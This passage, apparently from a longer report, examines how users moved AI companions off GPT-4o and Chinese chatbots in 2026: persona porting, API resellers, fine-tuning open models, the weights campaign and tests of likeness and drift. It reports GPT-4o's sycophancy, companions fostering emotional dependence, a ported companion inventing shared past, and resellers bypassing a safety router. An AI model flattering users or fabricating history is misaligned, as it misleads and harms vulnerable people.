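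### What moves and what stays behind

Moving a character to another company's model keeps the user's text but replaces nearly everything else that shapes a reply, including the model's weights, the developer's system prompt and the surrounding software.

| Part of the old companion | What produces it | What happens in a move |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and relationship | Persona text | Copies over, if the user can see the text |
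| Shared history | Memory files and old conversations | Copies over, but the new service decides how much of it the model receives |
| Voice | The service's speech software | Stays behind |
| Unprompted messages | A timer or other trigger in the service's software | Stay behind, unless the new service has something similar |
| Length of text the model can take in | The model and the subscription | Changes |
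| Memory search | The service's retrieval software | Changes |

A language model writes only when software gives it input. A companion that sends the first message of the day therefore needs a program that prompts the model when the user hasn't written anything. The files a user can export don't include that program.

Voice can matter more than text. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Zhan Wei, who spent three days adjusting her companion's speech, down to whether the end of a particular word rose or fell. They mostly talked by phone during her 40-minute journey home from work. A transcript of those calls would leave out most of what she had adjusted.

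Yezi, another user in the feature, had a companion modelled on a former boyfriend. When the service announced that it would remove such companions, she paid to have 35,000 messages exported, condensed them into a core memory of a few thousand characters, and connected a model to a role-playing app. The move took a few days. If the messages averaged 30 characters, the export contained about a million characters, and a 5,000-character summary would be about 1/200 of its length.

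Yezi was happy with the new companion, although it had no sense of time and couldn't remind her to go to bed or keep her company late into the night as the old one had. It also no longer seemed to have a life of its own, and talked only about whatever she brought up.

A different setting or app is more likely to fix the first problem than better persona text, because a model doesn't know the time unless the service includes it in the input. The second may be easier to fix, since a user can give the character a job, some friends and a daily routine in the persona text.

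Some users have no persona text to copy. Xiaojing, a graduate student, had talked for 673 days to a character someone else had created and made public. She couldn't transfer any of the conversations, so she described the character's personality and appearance by hand in another app, but its replies there were disjointed. Most guides to porting assume that the user wrote the character or can at least ask it to describe itself.

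### The same persona text on another model

Even a complete set of files can produce a different character, as Rob found when he moved Lani to Claude and Gemini. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online discussions of the removals, describes similar experiences among Chinese users. One user said that the companion's manner had changed after the move, and that it felt like losing a lover a second time.

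Persona text leaves many details of a character's behaviour unspecified, and each model fills them in according to its training. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and also appears in the 凤凰网 feature, had chosen a character described as considerate, understanding and slightly controlling, but always respectful of the other person's feelings. That description doesn't specify how often the character should be controlling, or about what. One model might make a jealous joke every evening, while another, trained to avoid possessive behaviour, might never make one.

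Models also differ in how readily they agree with people. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the most and least sycophantic models were 43 points apart when given no personal history. That difference was larger than the change two weeks of conversations made to any one model. A user who moves a companion to another model without changing its text may therefore find it noticeably more or less flattering.

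For the same reason, a user who leaves OpenAI exchanges its safety changes for another company's choices, which may be looser on romance and stricter on flattery, or the other way round.

### Reaching GPT-4o through the API

Some users wanted the original model rather than an imitation. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that nothing was changing in the API for the time being, so other companies could still build chat services on the model. Months earlier, Willison (2025) had suggested in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that a "small but determined rush" of users might move to such services.

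Such a service adds a system prompt and some saved history to the user's message, then sends everything to OpenAI's API with the name of the snapshot to run. OpenAI's computers run that snapshot and return the reply. The reply comes from GPT-4o's actual weights, but without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory.

The memory has to come from somewhere else. One of these services, just4o.chat, lets people import their memories from ChatGPT, which combines memory seeding with access to the old model. Its terms list psychological risks of using it. This warns users and may protect the company, but it doesn't change the model's replies.

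A competitor, gpt4oll, charges $4 a month to people who bring their own API key and pay OpenAI directly for what they use. Its top plan costs $28 and includes use of the model. Both plans include web search, image and file analysis, and saved conversations.

These services also don't use the router that moved sensitive messages to other models in ChatGPT. A website that requests a particular snapshot gets replies from that snapshot, even when the user is in distress, unless the website adds its own safeguard. Switching websites therefore removed one of OpenAI's safety changes for this group, without any special wording.

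In February 2026, OpenAI closed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, and the weights that remained available were not quite the same. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT4o*, a user who had built an app with its own permanent memory asked the company to preserve chatgpt-4o-latest as a snapshot, and not to offer the 2024 snapshots in its place. Without it, the app could keep all of its memories but would lose the model they came from.

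Users who moved from chatgpt-4o-latest to OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-5.1's chat version, would have had to move again a little over five months later, when OpenAI shut that model down on 23 July 2026.

Services like just4o.chat were always a temporary solution, because they depend on OpenAI, the company whose decision their customers were trying to escape. They now rely on the two surviving snapshots of GPT-4o, which are due to shut down in January 2027. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but that probably suits large business customers better than a website charging a few dollars a month. Without such an arrangement, just4o.chat will have no GPT-4o to offer after January.

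### China's rules on human-like AI

In China, several companies removed users' companions at almost the same time, as a new national regulation took effect on 15 July 2026. Five state agencies had issued the regulation, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, on 10 April. It covers services that simulate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service and work assistants are exempt if they provide no such interaction.

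According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, the Measures prohibit providers from accommodating users excessively or inducing emotional dependence that damages their real relationships. OpenAI chose its own targets for similar problems, which it calls sycophancy and emotional reliance, but the Measures impose a legal duty. Providers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, though the Measures contain no equivalent ban for adults.

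The Measures also require companies to let users copy and delete their conversations and, where possible, to announce the closure of a service in advance. But they set no minimum notice period, and they don't require a file format that another service could read.

This summary includes no requirement for companies to remove characters that adults have made. Three large general-purpose chatbots removed them anyway, while specialist companion apps stayed open with new restrictions.

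| Service | What the company did | Old conversations, or new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Removed its character feature on 30 June | Told users to copy or screenshot conversations beforehand, because they would no longer be displayed |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Removed characters on 15 July | Promised that users could view and save conversations until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Removed characters on 10 or 15 July; its notices differ | Told users to copy, screenshot or export before the shutdown |
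| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Kept characters | Blocked interaction in its mode for minors and added two-hour reminders |
| Xingye | Kept characters | Required guardians' details for minors, offered them fewer characters and closed to them from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Zhumengdao | Kept characters | Announced content reviews, clearer AI labels and more protection for minors |

Yuan and colleagues compiled these details from press reports and reproduced notices, and did not test the services. They caution that the timing cannot prove that the Measures caused any particular removal. A plausible explanation for the removals is that the Measures made companion characters more expensive to offer, though still legal. A company whose chatbot mostly answers questions and helps with work has less reason to accept that expense than one whose whole product is companionship.

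In its notice, ByteDance directed Doubao users to its other app, Maoxiang, to create new characters. One poster argued that if the law really required the removals on Doubao, it should have required them on Maoxiang too, and suspected that ByteDance wanted to move people to another product. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play. Some users called for a boycott or bad reviews of Maoxiang, and some called people who moved there "traitors". Maoxiang's existing users objected that they had companions to lose as well.

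### Getting the conversations out

Xiaojing saw the notice on 3 July, twelve days before the removal. OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice for GPT-4o. The export options were less useful than the notices suggest. According to 凤凰网, users could not export conversations in bulk and had to select messages by hand to save them or send them to a separate app. One poster in Yuan and colleagues' study said Doubao had no working export, while another said Qianwen allowed export and backup.

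Other users helped. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student who leads an emotional computing team at Peking University, released a free export tool. More than 200 people saved the tutorial, and dozens commented that they had revived their companions. The tool therefore worked for some people, but the comments can't establish how often, since people whose attempts failed would have had less reason to comment. One commenter, a heavy GPT-4o user, had been through the same loss with OpenAI.

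On the Chinese social network RedNote (Xiaohongshu), people shared tutorials, prompts and settings for connecting to models' APIs, and some sorted strangers' conversation histories. Others left their original accounts untouched in case the companies changed their minds. One user advised people to try transferring a companion if necessary but to keep the original. Many others stopped. Cheng Yu never tried to move her companion and still rereads their old conversations at night.

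### When a moved companion counted as the same one

Yuan and colleagues' study is the most direct evidence on whether users accepted the results. The team searched RedNote for posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026, using 55 combinations of search terms, and found 4,035 posts with images. A language model classified 1,556 of these as relevant, and its classifications matched the researchers' on 94.5% of a test sample of 200. The team then drew 120 posts at random, balanced for date, length and number of comments. Of these, 31 disappeared before the team collected the discussions, leaving 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

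The researchers read and coded all of this by hand. They did not try to estimate how common any view was, and the sample couldn't have supported an estimate. Of the 34 selected posts from after the shutdown, 14 had disappeared, so the evidence is thinnest for the weeks when people were finding out whether their moves had worked. Some commenters may never have had a companion. To protect the posters, the researchers paraphrased every quotation before translating it, so the quotations below are in the researchers' words.

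Users wanted the new service to store their shared past and the companion to use it. One user was satisfied because they could "still converse naturally" after the move and earlier details remained available. Another said the companion seemed unaware of their history and referred to events that had never happened between them. Rob had the same trouble with Grok. Users would probably not take an invented past as a sign of recognition.

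Users also judged how the companion treated them. A ported companion could have the right name and biography, say that it loved the user, and still seem wrong. One user said, "The loving words remained, but the responses no longer felt emotionally warm." Missing features also mattered. A companion that used to start conversations and now only answers is less present in the user's day, even if every answer is in character.

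Users disagreed about whether the rebuilt companion was the same one, and no fixed combination of character, model and memories settled the question. Some said "he is back", others called it "a copy" or "a stranger", and a few found it both familiar and unfamiliar and decided to wait. One user, who had rebuilt the character, the model and the memories in a new setting, felt the companion had returned. Another, after nearly three years with a companion, thought copying its memories and character would not necessarily make it the same one.

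These last two people may have been concerned with different things. The first judged how the new companion behaved, which a better model or a fuller archive could improve, while the second doubted whether any copy can be the original, which no better method would resolve. A community that counts only successful revivals will overlook people like the second user, who have little reason to attempt one.

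The same question came up when the companion app Soulmate AI closed in 2023. Jaime Banks studied its users' experiences in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, people understood the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. These interpretations seem to imply different attitudes to porting. Someone who believes a companion has departed can hope to meet it again in another app, while someone who believes it has died may see the new version as a replica at best. Someone who thinks of it as deleted data may just want a backup.

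### How far each kind of change reaches

When OpenAI changes or withdraws a model in ChatGPT, the decision affects only ChatGPT. A user can move the character to Claude or Grok the same day, where other companies' rules apply. If OpenAI also withdraws the model from its API, every website that resold it loses access too, but competitors' models are unaffected. Any safety benefit from the change or withdrawal therefore depends partly on how many users leave and where they go.

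A legal rule is harder to avoid by switching services. Someone who moved from Doubao to Maoxiang in July 2026 was still using a service that the Measures prohibit from accommodating users excessively or encouraging harmful dependence. But the Measures don't specify how companies should comply, and the six services responded very differently. The study also doesn't show whether characters on the surviving apps became any less flattering after 15 July. The visible changes are mostly reminders, labels and restrictions on minors, which are much easier to check than how a model talks to users.

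The rule also largely applies only within China. When selecting posts, Yuan and colleagues treated overseas services as unaffected by the Measures, and included posts about them only if they named one as a place to move to or compared it with the Chinese services.

Programs that people run at home are harder to regulate. The Measures impose duties on providers, and a model running on someone's own computer for private use has no provider that could add a reminder or switch it off. A regulator could still act against whoever distributes the program, but that would not remove copies that people already have. Some setups can seem fully local when they are not. If a program on the user's computer sends each message to a company's API, only the chat history is stored locally. One RedNote commenter warned that such a companion disappears when the company withdraws the model.

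Running the model at home brings other difficulties. One user described a local companion that could rarely start a conversation, and said that restoring its familiar emotional manner took considerable work. Many people also lack the necessary equipment. When somebody in one discussion recommended rebuilding locally, someone replied, "I do not have a computer." Another commenter suggested saving the conversations anyway, so that rebuilding would still be possible later.

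## Training open models to sound like the old one

Some users want to fine-tune an open model, one whose developer has published its weights, so that they no longer depend on a company's model. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, in this case the old model's replies. Unlike persona text, which changes the input to the function p, it changes p itself. The user keeps the resulting weights, so OpenAI can't undo the change with an update, a router or a shutdown, but nobody else will fix the model's faults.

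### From exported chats to training examples

The user starts by requesting an export of their ChatGPT history, which wasn't always easy around GPT-4o's retirement. *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) collected complaints from early February about download emails that never arrived and files that were corrupt or incomplete. Damore suspected either overload or a deliberate strategy, but a rush of departing users seems enough to explain the problems.

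Next, the user splits the history into pairs, each with a message (plus the conversation before it) and the old model's reply. Training then adjusts the open model's weights to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here θ is the open model's weights, x is the conversation so far, and y_t is the t-th fragment of the old reply. The loss is large when the open model gives the old reply a low probability. A fragment given a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, and one given 50% adds 0.7. If GPT-4o once answered news of a failed interview with "Tea first, post-mortem second," training makes that reply more probable after similar news. The sum usually covers only the old model's words, because including the user's messages would also train the open model to write the user's side of the conversation.

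Cleaning the pairs takes judgement, partly because GPT-4o's replies also depended on saved memories, which may be missing from the pairs. For example, GPT-4o might have asked about a dog's operation because a memory mentioned the dog. Without that memory in the input, training rewards the new model for inventing a dog. Some replies in the archive may also have come from other models, since ChatGPT began passing sensitive messages to them in September 2025. Cleaning is also the user's best chance to remove flattery while keeping the jokes.

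Finally, the user should compare the new model's replies with old ones that were not used in training, because a model trained on the same chats many times may have memorised them.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, Giorgi, who had little programming experience, asked how to build such an assistant using a large archive and the open model Mistral 7B. A volunteer advised getting a chatbot with searchable memory working before any training, then fine-tuning it on the archive and testing it again. Another person called the plan a fantasy that would need more than $100,000 of hardware. That may be true of running something like GPT-4o itself, but Giorgi wanted only its personality and continuity, in Georgian and English.

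### Low-rank adapters

Adjusting every weight in a model takes a lot of memory, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. BA can change W in at most 16 independent directions, which is often enough to change the model's manner.

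The trained matrices form a small file called an adapter. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a 35 MB adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights. A related method, QLoRA, saves more memory by storing the original weights less precisely.

### MirrorFlow and Project-4o

MirrorFlow is the most complete public software for this purpose. It began as a tool for training a model to write like its user. Its developer later added a second track, described in MirrorFlow's *Keep4o*, that turns a ChatGPT export into training data. This data is meant to help a model reproduce GPT-4o's tone, answer structure, and habits when asking for clarification, refusing requests and using tools.

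According to MirrorFlow's *Fine-tuning the Model*, the default is an Alibaba Qwen model with about 30 billion weights, trained with QLoRA at rank 16. The worked example uses a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. The default settings limit each training example to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, so the model can't learn habits that emerge only over longer conversations.

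Evaluation is optional and off by default. The project's pages include no comparison between a trained model and GPT-4o, and the developer warns that one training command still seems unusable.

Project-4o has a broader aim, to build a "4o-like AI with personality, natural conversation and RP [role-play] mode". Its volunteers plan to train LoRA adapters for models with 3 to 7 billion weights and want to avoid an "overly-safe corporate tone". The project had one public repository with five recorded changes, and it had not released a model to evaluate.

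Damore's OpenSource4o campaign also offers guides for running a companion at home. The easier one uses a model with 7 billion weights. A more ambitious one, still unfinished in February 2026, was meant for "67B models like DeepSeek-V3". DeepSeek-V3 actually has 671 billion weights, so hardware bought for a 67-billion-weight model would be inadequate.

In its guide to model distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), OpenAI advises developers to create an evaluation before collecting GPT-4o's answers. Without one, a hobbyist can't easily tell whether another week of training helped.

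### Style and ability

Imitation copies style much more readily than knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on up to 150 million tokens from conversations with ChatGPT. They compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The table's last column compares two ChatGPT answers with each other, which gives a rough upper limit.

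| Measure of style | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Shared words with ChatGPT's answer (score) | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models learned most of ChatGPT's style early. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the larger model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had made the model sound confident without teaching it the facts. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written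 for this kind of test, it scored 27. Imitating a narrow behaviour is therefore far more realistic than copying all of a model's abilities.

This ability gap matters less now that open models have improved enormously. Gudibande and colleagues expected that anyone with an equally capable model could easily copy another model's persona. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, roughly matches GPT-5.6, which is far newer than GPT-4o. A model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card is still likely to be weaker, particularly in a language such as Georgian.

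A committed user probably has enough text to train a model to imitate the old one's style. *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA* (2024) found that 2 MB was generally enough for imitating style, and that much less might be enough if the model trained on it several times. In English, 2 MB is about 330,000 words, which a user receiving 20 replies a day of 150 words each would accumulate in under four months.

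Fine-tuning is a less dependable way to teach a model shared history. In the same study, adding interviews that contained the answers to a factual questionnaire improved the models' results only within the margin of error. Facts such as pets' names and birthdays are better kept in a memory file, where the user can also correct them.

An open model trained to imitate the old model's style can also learn how it handles risky requests. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the original open models because they had learned ChatGPT's way of declining. A model trained on GPT-4o's replies could likewise inherit its sycophancy and some of its refusals.

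### What happens when the base model changes

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a user who switches to a better open model has to transfer the personality again. *Heirloom*, published in November 2026, tests this problem under controlled conditions, though with a much simpler kind of personality. Chen and colleagues wanted a phone to keep a user's preferences when the manufacturer replaces the phone's language model.

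Their main test used data from 19 people, who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films with one of 15 labels, such as "dark comedy". The researchers trained a personal adapter for each user and then switched to a newer model. With Heirloom, the old personalised model first estimates how likely the user would be to choose each label for up to 128 stored film descriptions. The phone then unloads the old model and trains an adapter for the new one to match those estimates. The phone doesn't need to have kept the user's own tags.

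The table gives the percentage of test films that each version tagged as the user had.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with a general film-tagging adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model taught by the old model without the personal adapter | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
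| New model taught by the old personalised model (Heirloom) | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| New model trained on the user's own tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

Heirloom kept essentially all of the old accuracy. The control in the third row used the same films and training but a teacher with no information about the user, and it lost 10 to 15 points. So the benefit came from the user's preferences, not just from extra practice at tagging films.

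Copying the old adapter directly worked badly. Even when the new model was only a retrained version of the old one with the same structure, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off.

People trying to rebuild GPT-4o can't use Heirloom in the same way, because it needs the old model to be running, and OpenAI has shut down chatgpt-4o-latest. But they have kept the old model's answers, which Heirloom's users are assumed to have thrown away. Their situation is closer to the last row of the table. The archive of answers is more useful than any adapter made from it, because they can train each new open model on it.

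A companion's voice is also much harder to imitate and score than a choice among 15 labels. Chen and colleagues' closest task was writing headlines in a user's style, where training on the user's real headlines still beat Heirloom. Heirloom also tended to preserve the old model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, which is a drawback if the old model flattered its users.

### Narrow samples, private chats and OpenAI's terms

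One person's archive shows how GPT-4o talked to that person about their usual subjects. Someone who used it for fantasy stories has few examples of it discussing tax or consoling a stranger, so an open model trained on those chats will probably keep its original style in such conversations. This is a minor problem for a private companion but a serious one for a project like Project-4o, which aims for a model that many people would recognise and so would need chats from many users.

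Pooling chats creates a serious privacy problem. An export can contain years of medical worries, work documents and other people's secrets. MirrorFlow's developer warns users that exports are "highly private" and should stay out of public code repositories, but also invites them to send their exported archives over X or Telegram. MirrorFlow's optional cleaning step passes the text to a language model, so the chats stay on the user's own hardware only if that model runs there too. Sharing just the adapter is safer, but Chen and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in an adapter's training data.

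The legal position is unclear. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give users ownership of ChatGPT's output but forbid them to use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business Terms* similarly restrict companies and API customers, so using GPT-4o's surviving snapshots to train another model would be risky. The *Terms of Use* don't define competition. A companion that one person runs at home deprives OpenAI of at most one subscription, while a public replacement for GPT-4o looks much more like a competitor.

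Hartford, who develops open models, argues that the ban applies only to the account holder, so anyone who receives shared chats could train on them freely. This is his interpretation of the contract, not a court's. Even if he is right, OpenAI can close the account of the person who shared the chats for breaking its terms.

### The campaign for GPT-4o's weights

As the February retirement approached, campaigners began asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, which would make imitating the model unnecessary. *Save GPT-4o*, the petition that had disputed the 0.1% figure, asked for a licence limited to non-commercial research, and the #keep4o movement demanded text-only weights. Foster's petition to OpenAI asked for the weights of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, along with the models' safety evaluations.

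These petitions drew modest support. According to 量子位, *Save GPT-4o* had 472 signatures by 11 October, about 2% of the number on the older petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. Damore's petition had more than 1,234 signatures by 14 February. Most people who missed GPT-4o probably wanted a working chatbot more than the model's weights.

In late July, an alliance called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. Failing that, it wanted a public promise not to delete the model. On 7 October, a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed "archival open weights" for retired models, under which OpenAI would release the finished model but keep its training data, methods and internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe. 量子位 reported that OpenAI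 had not responded to the campaign by 11 October.

BlueBeba's best argument is that OpenAI treats GPT-4o as too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away. Supporters also point to precedent. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of its older Grok models, and OpenAI notes in its case for open weights that it has released other models, including GPT-2. Damore's main petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argues that the model served as assistive technology for disabled users. That gives some people a stronger claim to continued access, but doesn't show that publishing the weights is the best way to provide it.

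The alliance's safety argument is weaker than it looks. It relies on OpenAI's August 2024 system card, which rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But the card rated persuasion borderline medium, and persuasion is closer to what the lawsuits allege. The card also predates the version the alliance wants, which Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Mar 2025)* dates to 27 March 2025. The #keep4o movement's own press release quotes an OpenAI researcher who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". His post on X was not company policy, but it suggests why some staff would oppose a release.

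Publishing weights is also irreversible, as The State of AI points out. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025, but it could never withdraw a published version that flattered users or encouraged dependence. Dean Ball, an OpenAI official, said in July while discussing Kimi K3 that open release makes AI "ungovernable", according to Dellinger. That objection is weaker for GPT-4o, because Kimi K3 is far more capable and Ball added that he might accept the release even of a model that added that much risk.

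OpenAI also has commercial reasons to refuse. When it released two open models in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an analyst's view that it had deliberately used only publicly known design elements, to avoid exposing the technology behind models like GPT-4o. Releasing GPT-4o's weights would reveal much of its design, so BlueBeba's distinction between the dish and the recipe only partly holds. Fortune (2025) had noted that April that OpenAI had previously cited the risk of Chinese companies using its open models to improve their own. That is a poor reason to protect a model from 2024 now that Chinese models rival much newer American ones.

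OpenAI later signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Campaigners can fairly cite the letter against OpenAI, but supporting open models in general doesn't commit a company to releasing any particular one.

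Even if OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, most people could not run the model on their own computers. OpenAI has never published its size, and the petitioners' guesses range from about 200 billion to 500 billion weights. Even when compressed to half a byte per weight, a model that size would need 100 to 250 GB of memory, and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Most users would still depend on a hosting company, though they could change hosts without losing the model.

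## How closely the rebuilt character matches the original

People who rebuild a companion tend to combine three judgments into a single verdict. Likeness is whether the new model writes as the old one did. Persistence is whether it still does so late in a long conversation. Acceptance is whether the user regards the result as the same character. A user might accept a poor imitation, or reject one that a stranger couldn't distinguish from GPT-4o.

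### A blind test of likeness

A researcher can measure likeness with a blind test. Each judge sees a message and two replies in random order, one from GPT-4o and one from the reconstruction, and picks the original. Judges will be right 50% of the time if they can't tell the replies apart and 100% of the time if they always recognise GPT-4o. A score well below 50% would mean that judges notice a difference but mistake the imitation for the original, as they might if it exaggerated GPT-4o's habits.

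Suppose ten judges each see 20 pairs and get 130 of the 200 right, or 65%. If judges recognise the original in a share r of the pairs and guess on the rest, then

share correct = r + (1 − r) / 2

so r = 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. Something gave the imitation away in 30% of the pairs.

The researcher should also test the newer model without any persona text. If judges are right 90% of the time without the text and 65% of the time with it, the text has cut their lead over chance (50%) from 40 points to 15, which removes 62.5% of the detectable difference.

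A small test can easily mislead. A user who gets 13 of 20 pairs right scores 65%, but someone guessing would do at least that well about 13% of the time. Showing that a reconstruction is nearly indistinguishable from GPT-4o would take roughly 1,000 judgements, which give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The original and rebuilt models need the same memories in a test, or a detail such as a dog's name will reveal which one wrote a reply. The old replies used in the test must also be left out of the reconstruction's sample file, because a model can copy them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes one model that reused so much of an author's text that its imitation was partly copying. Under instructions not to reuse phrases, most of the other models repeated themselves less than human reviewers do, even though favourite phrases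 are part of a person's style.

The researcher also has to decide which GPT-4o counts as the original. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 personality traits in several families of models. On average, the largest difference on a trait between any two models in a family was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Gemini and Claude. That comparison left out GPT-4o because it was older than the rest, but OpenAI also updated GPT-4o's personality repeatedly. Having judges compare GPT-4o's two surviving snapshots would provide a useful benchmark. If judges can tell the snapshots apart 60% of the time, a reconstruction they can tell from GPT-4o 60% of the time is about as close to GPT-4o as the snapshots are to each other.

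Researchers must run that comparison before the snapshots shut down in January 2027. After that, they will have only saved replies.

### The nearest published comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of a community-made setup against GPT-4o itself. The closest study compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, both without persona text. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations for purposes such as venting and getting sensitive life advice. Each message went to both chatgpt-4o-latest and GPT-5's chat model, and the evaluators didn't know which model wrote which reply. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied.

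Surge AI concludes that evaluators clearly preferred GPT-4o, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight if they had no real preference. The result also doesn't measure how similar the models are, because people can rate two replies as equally good and still see at once that different models wrote them. Evaluators said GPT-4o was casual and often used emoji, while GPT-5 was more formal and often ended by offering to do more. A judge who knew this could probably pick out GPT-4o most of the time.

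Persona text can easily add emoji and remove the offers at the end of replies, so a reconstruction might do much better than plain GPT-5 in a blind test. A complete match would also bring back GPT-4o's sycophancy, which evaluators noticed in 9% of its replies, compared with 2% of GPT-5's.

VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a public site that asked people which they preferred of unlabelled replies from the two models. The results that users posted on social media were split, but they may not be representative because users chose whether to post them.

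### What software can detect

A computer program can test a match much more strictly than a person can. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, 53.1% after another model paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Guessing would give 14%.

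But when Armstrong added examples of rewritten text to a classifier's training data, the classifier identified the source more than 99% of the time. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that classifiers could identify which model wrote a reply even after it was paraphrased or translated.

Removing one model's traces from a text is also easier than adding another's. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six existing methods for rewriting one model's summary so that it passes for a chosen other model's. The best method succeeded only 33.1% of the time, while a system they built for the task succeeded 60.8% of the time.

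These experiments used summaries and financial text, so they give only a rough idea of what persona text can do in a conversation. A newer model that imitates GPT-4o will probably keep some of its own habits, which software could detect. That need not matter to the user, since *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* notes that text which fails a software check may still convince people.

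### After a hundred messages

A test on single replies doesn't show whether a character lasts through a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using persona text for eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. Each model held conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any in a large public collection of real chats. In half of these conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in the rest the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

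A separate model scored the replies for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with a researcher's on a sample of 250. All three scores fell as the conversations grew longer, and they fell further when the user wanted practical help.

The models were reverting to their ordinary manner rather than becoming erratic. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's and towards the answers the same model gave without persona text. The researchers also used software to find combinations of words that distinguished the character's replies from the model's default replies. It found 41% fewer at the end of the conversations than at the start. Larger models kept to the character better but still drifted.

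Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as a conversation grows, it dilutes the persona text. A persona text of 5,000 characters is about 1,000 tokens. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of the longest in the study, it makes up about 1% of what the model receives.

A rebuilt GPT-4o companion would therefore drift towards the manner of whatever model it runs on, probably sooner if the user keeps asking about spreadsheets than if they ask about its day. It is unclear how far it would drift on a current ChatGPT model, because the study included none of OpenAI's models and OpenAI has since worked on this problem. The characters in the study were also famous, so the models may have known them from training, whereas they would not know a private companion.

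The original character wasn't perfectly stable either. *My Boyfriend is AI* records complaints that companions' personalities drifted even when the model version stayed the same. A fair test would therefore compare the reconstruction's hundredth reply with GPT-4o's hundredth reply.

### When conversation recovers but the identity doesn't

Drift is gradual, but a character can also disappear in a single turn. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, an AI agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, with software prompting it at intervals to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, the user greeted Paul, and the agent replied as though Paul were somebody else.

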